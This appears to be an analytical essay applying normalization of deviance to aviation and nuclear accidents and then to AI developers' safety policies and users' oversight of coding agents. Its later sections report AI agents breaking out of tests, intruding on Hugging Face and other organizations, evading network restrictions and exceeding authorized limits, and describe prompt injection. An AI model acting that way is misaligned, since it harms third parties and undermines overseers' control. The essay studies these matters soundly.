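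The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots had not done a complete check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs in the aircraft.

The order of the flights suggests that the pilots' habit of skipping checks got worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks by takeoff number. The pilots did at least a partial check before 7 of the first 10 recorded takeoffs, but before only 11 of the next 165. The reason they did more checks at the start is unknown.

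The NTSB thought "procedural drift" had probably played a role. When a check never finds anything, pilots may come to see it as unimportant and stop doing it. The two pilots had flown almost exclusively with each other for years, so their habits could change together without anyone noticing. Large airlines constantly pair pilots who have never met and who need the standard procedures to work together.

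Under the company's manual, pilots had to complete all checklists and could be fired for ignoring procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The company had no program for monitoring flight data, and it passed a safety audit in 2012 that did not include watching the crew fly. The NTSB admitted that there was little hard evidence about the pilots' motives, since both had died.

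Bedford is another case that investigators examined because of a crash, but the NTSB also asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), an industry group, to find out how often other crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) reports the results for 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015.

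| Check before takeoff | Bedford crew, previous 175 takeoffs | Industry sample, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1%) | 82.34% |
| Partial | 16 (9%) | 15.62% |
| None | 157 (90%) | 2.03% |

Crews therefore departed from the rule on nearly 18 percent of flights in a sample not selected for accidents. That answers part of the objection, since the skipped checks did not come to light only because of a crash. But 25,381 flights took off after an incomplete check or none, so an incomplete check in a crew's past is weak evidence that the crew will have an accident. The Bedford pilots were unusual mainly in how often they did no check at all.

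The 18 percent figure may overstate how many crews knowingly broke the rule. NBAA counted a check as complete only if every required surface moved fully in both directions, and manufacturers describe the check differently, so some pilots probably believed they had completed it. Flight recorders also can't show whether colleagues had accepted a shortcut. But the rate could be higher among operators that didn't monitor flight data. Only about 1 percent of business aircraft operators did, and they are probably more careful than most.

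In NBAA's figures, the overall rate moved between about 13 and 22 percent from month to month without a clear trend. Flights with no check averaged 2.80 percent before the Bedford crash and 1.47 percent after it, but by the end of 2015 the rate had risen to 2.03 percent. Partial checks hardly changed. I think this looks more like a settled habit than a worsening one, and even a widely publicized crash barely changed it.

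Airline crews also break rules. The NTSB cites audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013 that found crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49 percent of flights.

### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airlines set limits on things like speed, flight path and engine power during the approach to a runway. An approach outside these limits below a certain height is unstable, and most airlines require the pilots to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable. Pilots go around in only about 3 percent of those, so roughly one approach in 26 continues despite the rule.

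Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2013), in *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?*, surveyed 2,340 pilots about unstable approaches. Each pilot recalled one that had ended in either a landing or a go-around, and pilots who had experienced both were randomly assigned which to recall. Those who recalled a landing remembered much less risk, expected less company support for going around, and were more tolerant of deviations. Smith and colleagues describe this as normalization of deviance. But these pilots also knew they had landed safely, which may have made them remember the approach as less dangerous.

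These figures, unlike most evidence on normalization of deviance, allow a rough comparison between flights that broke a standard and flights that met it. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, by the airlines' trade association IATA, lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26 percent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If 4 percent of all approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is about eight times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident.

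That estimate could easily be too high. The two percentages come from different sources, and investigators decide what contributed to an accident after they know it happened. Bad weather can also make an approach unstable and cause an accident by itself. Still, the estimate is some evidence that exceeding this limit is dangerous, even though pilots who exceed it almost never have an accident.

The limit may still be too strict in places. Garvey and Salerno report in *FSF Finds 'Psychological Drivers Of Noncompliance' Regarding Go-Around Policies* that the findings led the Flight Safety Foundation to rework its own criteria for a stable approach. When 97 percent of crews ignore a rule, they may have normalized a danger, or the rule may cover many approaches that are safe to continue. Both could be true, because crews learn to ignore a rule that often forbids safe approaches, even when an approach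 is dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

Some of this history fits Vaughan's account. In 2017 Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It decided that the fault did not affect safety, planned to fix it in 2020 and continued delivering aircraft. Boeing knew the aircraft departed from their design and officially accepted the departure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

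MCAS itself doesn't fit the pattern well. It was new, and the first crash came about 17 months after the 737 MAX entered service, so there was no long series of damaged parts and safe returns to change anyone's idea of what was normal. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development, raising the limit on how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. But that was a design change, and nothing suggests that engineers justified it by pointing to earlier exceptions.

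Commercial calculation explains Boeing's decisions about training better than normalization of deviance does. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

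This was deception, whereas structural secrecy requires no one to hide anything. But Boeing had no reason to expect two crashes, which cost it far more than the training would have. As with Challenger, money may instead have influenced how much evidence of danger people demanded.

### Three Mile Island

Banja lists Three Mile Island among the disasters that followed years of flaws and broken protocols. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators did not realize this for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

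The valve's history is a good example of a normalized departure. A high temperature in the pipe beyond it was meant to indicate that it was open, and the written procedure required operators to close a second valve if the reading passed 200 degrees Fahrenheit. But a valve had been leaking into that pipe for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. When the temperature rose on the morning of the accident, they attributed the rise to the leak.

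The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different explanation in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody has foreseen. If the parts are also tightly coupled, trouble in one spreads quickly to others, and operators have little time to work out what is happening. Serious accidents are then bound to happen occasionally, even if everyone follows the rules.

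Much of that morning fits Perrow's theory. The main water supply to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. Other instruments made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They did this because their training had not prepared them for the situation, not because they had grown used to a leak.

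The two theories are compatible here, since the accepted leak removed a clue that might have helped the operators understand a confusing set of failures. They differ more about prevention. Sedlar and colleagues contrast Perrow with Barry Turner, a British sociologist who held that accidents develop over long periods and that people can prevent them by acting on the warning signs. Three Mile Island partly supports Turner's view. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the cooling, but the reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

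### What would count against the theory

After almost any accident, someone could find an earlier departure from a rule and claim that the organization had normalized it. A fair test must also be able to show that it had not, and it works best on records made before anyone knew the outcome.

If harmless departures make later ones easier to accept, departures should become more frequent, become larger or draw less comment the longer nothing goes wrong. If people broke a rule as often in an organization's first week as in its fifth year, the rule is probably bad or people have too little time to follow it. A steady rate is harder to interpret when the records begin late, as NBAA's did, because the habit may have formed earlier.

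The theory would also be a poor explanation if an organization accepted an anomaly, got a worse result than it had predicted, and then returned to the original limit. It would fit poorly if nobody had noticed the departure, because people can't accept something they don't know about. If internal messages showed that managers thought a practice was dangerous and hid it, calculation or fear would be a better explanation.

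Even clear evidence of normalization would not prove that it caused an accident. To show causation, investigators would need to compare similar groups and find more harm among those that had departed from the standard than among those that had kept to it.

How people behave in front of outsiders is also useful evidence. AINonline's *NTSB Docket Reveals Cockpit Warning Before GIV Crash* (2015) reports that a contract pilot told investigators that the captain who died at Bedford had done complete control checks before each of their flights together. If the pilot remembered correctly, the captain still knew that skipping the check was a departure from procedure, and whatever he had come to accept as normal applied only when he flew with his usual partner.

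## AI developers across successive releases

AI developers release new models every few months, and each time they have to decide whether the model is safe enough. They keep most of their internal records private, so outsiders can't trace these decisions as investigators traced NASA's. But several developers publish a safety framework, a policy on the safeguards required for different capabilities or risks. They date each revision, so anyone can see how a company's standard has changed.

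Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to the same drift as NASA. They think a developer could complete all its safety procedures and still drift toward disaster, because the drift happens through those procedures. They base this on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and on four conditions they find in AI development today.

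### Four conditions for drift

The first condition is production pressure. A handful of companies compete for customers and prestige, and rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure. Barkett and colleagues think this has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay a release must show that the model is dangerous, just as Thiokol's engineers had to show that the O-rings were. Three of the four works they cite for this reversal date from 2014 to 2018, so those three can't document how companies make release decisions now.

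The second is false assurance from past success. A developer runs a model through standard tests and releases it, and when nothing terrible happens, people conclude that the model and the tests were sound. The next model then starts from a higher level of accepted risk. This is the argument from a clean record, and it has an added problem here because the next model is usually more capable than any model in the record. However, Barkett and colleagues don't quote any developer defending a release this way.

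The third is structural secrecy. Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a worrying test result may never influence the release decision. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left and publicly accused their employers of putting products first. But Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work until May 2024, wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. Those leaders had apparently heard his concerns and weighed them differently, which is closer to production pressure than to structural secrecy.

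The fourth condition is weak independent oversight. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work that the FAA was supposed to oversee. They add that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so outside experts fall further behind every year. The comparison with Boeing is fair, but Barkett and colleagues describe an erosion of oversight, and AI developers never had a strong regulator whose independence could erode.

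Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence, because a full record of normalization becomes available only after a disaster. They also note that staff departures and revised policies are what one would expect from organizations learning under difficult conditions. It is often unclear whether odd behavior by an AI model is an anomaly at all, unlike the erosion of an O-ring, which engineers can measure. AI developers also know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

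They are less careful with the review by Sedlar and colleagues. They say it found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it examined, but the review can't show how common the dynamics are.

Normalization of deviance is also hard to apply to AI developers, because it requires a standard from which people depart. Barkett and colleagues argue that a young industry has no mature standard, so whatever companies commonly do becomes the standard. That may be dangerous, but it isn't normalization of deviance if the company never had a rule to break. Safety frameworks partly solve this problem, because each company has written down its own standard.

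### A test for telling learning from normalization

Barkett and colleagues propose using revisions to these frameworks as evidence of whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. They expect a company that is learning to make revisions after new safety information emerges, and to refine or strengthen its thresholds. They expect a company that is normalizing deviance to make revisions after competitive events, adopt more permissive language, and entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors. They leave the test to others.

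The date of a revision is weak evidence that a company was responding to a competitor, because AI companies release models so often. If rivals released important models at random times, once every three weeks on average, about 74 percent of randomly chosen dates would fall within two weeks of a release. Most revisions would therefore seem to follow or anticipate a competitor's release even if they were unrelated to it. The direction of a change and the company's stated reason are more informative.

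The test also counts every response to competition as normalization. But a company might deliberately loosen a rule because it has considered its rivals and decided that the rule no longer makes sense, without anyone having first grown used to breaking it. So the test is better at showing that a change was not learning than at showing that it was normalization.

A company's policy and its conduct can move in opposite directions. The company could keep a strict rule and ignore it, or drop the rule and become more cautious.

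### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original design, which matched capability levels with required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

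Anthropic (2026) lists its reasons for each revision up to version 3.3, and the changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* continues to version 3.4. The main changes were these:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between full evaluations; no fixed safety buffer | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more outside input |
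| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Explicit statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
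| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear, since Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Version 2.0 comes closest to what happened at NASA. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and changed some test tasks without changing the policy that specified them. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer the policy called for between a tested model and a dangerous one.

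Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then loosened some of the rules it had failed to follow. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, adding about 30 times the length of the actual delay. It also replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

NASA also found a departure from its standard, judged it harmless and widened the standard to include it. But Anthropic had a safety reason for its change, since teams rushing to meet a three-month deadline were producing worse evaluations, and it disclosed the lapses itself. The buffer is a harder case because Anthropic's explanation was that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one with confidence, and that uncertainty is also a reason to want a large buffer.

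In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that only a small number of employees could steal a model. It cited no new incident or test result.

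Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, so the company had relaxed the rule just before it had to comply. Production pressure could explain the timing, but people also tend to find the faults in a requirement when they first try to implement it.

### The pledge to pause

The safety levels in Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

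Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what the company planned to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
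- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

Anthropic called the problem one of collective action. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told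 TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Their complaint has some force, because a promise to pause matters most when keeping it is difficult, and a promise that can be dropped because of competition never offered much protection against competitive pressure.

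On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The growing uncertainty was a good reason to rewrite the tests but hardly justified dropping the pledge to pause.

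The collective action argument is serious, but it addresses whether a lone pause would make the world safer. The old pledge was also about whether Anthropic's own model would be safe, and the argument contains no new evidence on that. The main change in version 3.0 therefore counts as normalization by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, since Anthropic loosened a commitment, cited competition and wrote competitors into the new rule.

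It still doesn't fit the definition very well, because Anthropic hadn't repeatedly broken the pledge and grown used to doing so. The company publicly changed the pledge and argued for the change before pausing alone had ever put it at a disadvantage. Deliberate calculation seems a better description. Normalization could come later, if people who never worked under the old pledge treat version 3.0 as the normal starting point and ask to loosen it a little further.

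Version 3.0 also contains some protection against that. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger small, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says it will try not to lower goals just because it has missed them, which would rule out the kind of change it made in 2024.

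Anthropic's goals are not binding, but the company keeps old versions of them online, which makes it easier to compare its progress with its original promises. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of outside bug bounty participants.

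### A threshold at 1.97

Anthropic has come very close to its own threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 defined the threshold as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold. It would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that this had proved hard to define.

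The changes look suspicious because Anthropic was approaching the limit while redefining it. After the changes, Anthropic reported in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below the limit. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the limit by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this view.

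On November 10, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. A company loosening a threshold to avoid meeting it would be very unlikely to declare it met on that basis. The July change also doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic avoid the threshold, since its progress was speeding up.

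But crossing the threshold now has milder consequences than under the old pledge, which would have required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's plans at this point include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, more systematic checks on how its models behave, and reports subject to outside review.

Outsiders have little chance to check the forecasts behind the decision. Anthropic redacted some of them, so METR could not publish those. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster.

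Anthropic has also narrowed access inside the company. In Version 3.0, it promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, it has promised them only to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. This confidentiality is deliberate, so it is not structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, but it also leaves fewer people who can notice a mistake.

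Zinner also found a change in the filings. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI promised to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below, and to stop developing any model that scored above "high".

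OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. The new version required models with "High" capability to have sufficient safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability to have them during development as well. It added a clause saying that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, that a stricter rule at one company may do little for the public once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

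Critics doubted that the new framework was binding. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sam Coggins and colleagues whose title states that the framework does not guarantee any practices for reducing AI risk. Four days before OpenAI published the revision, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after the revision.

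The clause allowed OpenAI to loosen safeguards later, with a competitor's conduct as the precedent, but did not itself loosen any. OpenAI may lower its standard toward that of the least careful developer, but not below it. Anthropic's second promise works in the opposite direction, since it requires Anthropic to match competitors that have strong precautions.

Under the test of learning and normalization, this clause loosens the rule in a way tied to competition. But OpenAI made the change openly and in advance, as Anthropic did with version 3.0, so the clause is weak evidence that anyone had grown used to breaking the old rule.

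### Models that broke out of their tests

Changes in what developers accept should also show up in how they handle anomalies. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and intruded on other organizations' systems, but so far without significant consequences, so many of these incidents resemble near misses.

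In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as proof that concern about AI models acting against their developers' wishes is no longer hypothetical. The incident does show this, but showing normalization would also require evidence that OpenAI had seen smaller escapes before and accepted them.

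OpenAI was slow to recognize its part in the attack. Its August technical report and Fortune's coverage indicate that it found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. This suggests a failure to notice, and an organization has to notice an anomaly before it can accept or refuse it.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations it had configured incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluations dated back to April. The breaches could have been a warning to OpenAI, but Anthropic had not disclosed them publicly before the attack on Hugging Face.

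Anthropic's first explanation, in a letter to Congress quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that its models had bad goals. NASA's engineers likewise traced erosion to local causes and fixed them. But a real local cause may be only part of the explanation. A misconfigured test may explain how a model got access to outside systems, but it doesn't explain why the model then broke into them.

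Anthropic later walked back the statement, which reopened the question. In an August 31 post, the company said it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In a July post, OpenAI described finding a problem with a model built for long tasks, pausing the model, fixing the problem and restoring the model. Careful engineers do roughly the same, and so did NASA with the O-rings. The important questions are whether the fix addresses the cause and how the developer responds if the problem comes back.

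### Pauses and delays

OpenAI's problem did come back, and the company responded more strongly. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much broader pause of training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

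OpenAI's response was close to the opposite of NASA's response to the O-ring damage. NASA kept launching as new kinds of damage appeared, whereas OpenAI paused more widely after the second failure than after the first, and then gave up a planned release. Its decisions followed new safety information despite a strong commercial reason to carry on, as Barkett and colleagues would expect if it were learning. But the incidents were also public and embarrassing, and a few months is a short time to judge. NASA also responded to foam losses with more repairs and analysis at first.

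Anthropic's largest delay was postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30 and said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic used the time to improve its security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 issues. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

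According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving over 100 more. It also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the setbacks to its launches costly. The setbacks came within weeks of the company's November 19 stock market debut, when investor pressure would have favored going faster.

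These decisions are good evidence against steady drift. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, and then slowed down voluntarily. Anyone who coded only the text of its policy would have missed the slowdown. In reply to criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei has also listed earlier decisions that cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks that outside circumstances forced some of them.

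The measures are also weaker than Amodei himself recommends. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may extend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even the best current practice at Anthropic badly inadequate.

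Outside evaluators may make later decisions easier to judge. In September Anthropic committed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei writes that the evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. They could see whether people inside the company cite earlier releases as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues suspect that this happens but can't demonstrate it from public documents.

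Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It will decide the same month whether to start training its next model. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. Unless Anthropic states beforehand what progress it requires, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has met its standard or merely become comfortable with the remaining risk.

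## Users who check AI agents less after each success

An AI agent can edit files, run commands and use the internet to complete a task, and its user must decide how closely to watch it. Users make this small version of the release decision many times a day.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued on his blog, Embrace The Red, that vendors and users were normalizing deviance. In his view, they should treat a language model's output as untrustworthy because models don't follow instructions consistently. The danger is greatest when an attacker is involved. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads them may follow them. Companies still let model output trigger actions with serious consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they reason that "it worked last time," as Rehberger put it, and drop one check after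 another.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay. The subject worried him because prompt injection had not yet caused economic damage that makes headlines, and he wondered whether anyone would care about it until it did.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for the shuttle, because attackers can choose when to attack. They may have no reason to attack an agent until its user connects it to something worth stealing, so months without an attack are little evidence that later months will be safe.

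Willison had always separated vibe coding, which means accepting an agent's code without reading it, from professional work with agents. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he later described the "disturbing realization" that he had stopped reading every line as agents became more reliable, even for systems in real use. He compared this to relying on a service built by another team, whose code you read only when something breaks, and he named normalization of deviance as the risk. The comparison is imperfect because another team has usually reviewed its own code before anyone relies on it.

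### From one approval to automatic approval

A developer might start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the mode that asks permission before running a command or changing a file. At first she reads every request. After approving the same test command thirty times, she clicks "don't ask again". Next she writes a rule that approves a whole class of commands, and later she switches the prompts off. She can now give the agent longer jobs, which require more access, perhaps to the internet or a company database.

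Some of these steps are larger than they look. A rule that approves every Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were as broad as the Python one, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

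Whether this is deviance depends on who set the standard. A hobbyist is free to switch off the prompts, but an engineer who does so when her employer expects her to review each action has departed from a standard. If her colleagues do the same, the group may come to accept it. Anthropic reports that tiredness with the prompts was pushing engineers at Gusto, one of its customers, toward bypassing permission checks entirely.

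### New and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its public API. Anthropic found that new users let Claude run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, while users with 750 or more sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concluded that as people gain experience, they stop reviewing each action and step in only when they need to.

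The longest stretches of work also grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from nearly 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January. The increase was smooth even though new models came out during those months, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

The rise in automatic approval is hard to interpret. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people finding the setting they preferred, as Anthropic acknowledges. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026 had averaged about five a day. If these heavy users were keener on automation from the start, as they may have been, the gap between 20 and 40 percent overstates how much individual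 users changed.

The extra interruptions are ambiguous too. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Her interruption rate would rise after she turned them off, even if she objected no more often than before. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something important.

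Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 57 percent watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Sixty-five percent said they had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but this kind of monitoring seems better at keeping work on track than at preventing harm.

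Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards. This counts against the idea that experienced users have merely replaced one form of checking with another, although the survey relies on self-reports.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97 percent. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. A more useful measure is how often users catch requests they should refuse.

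Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

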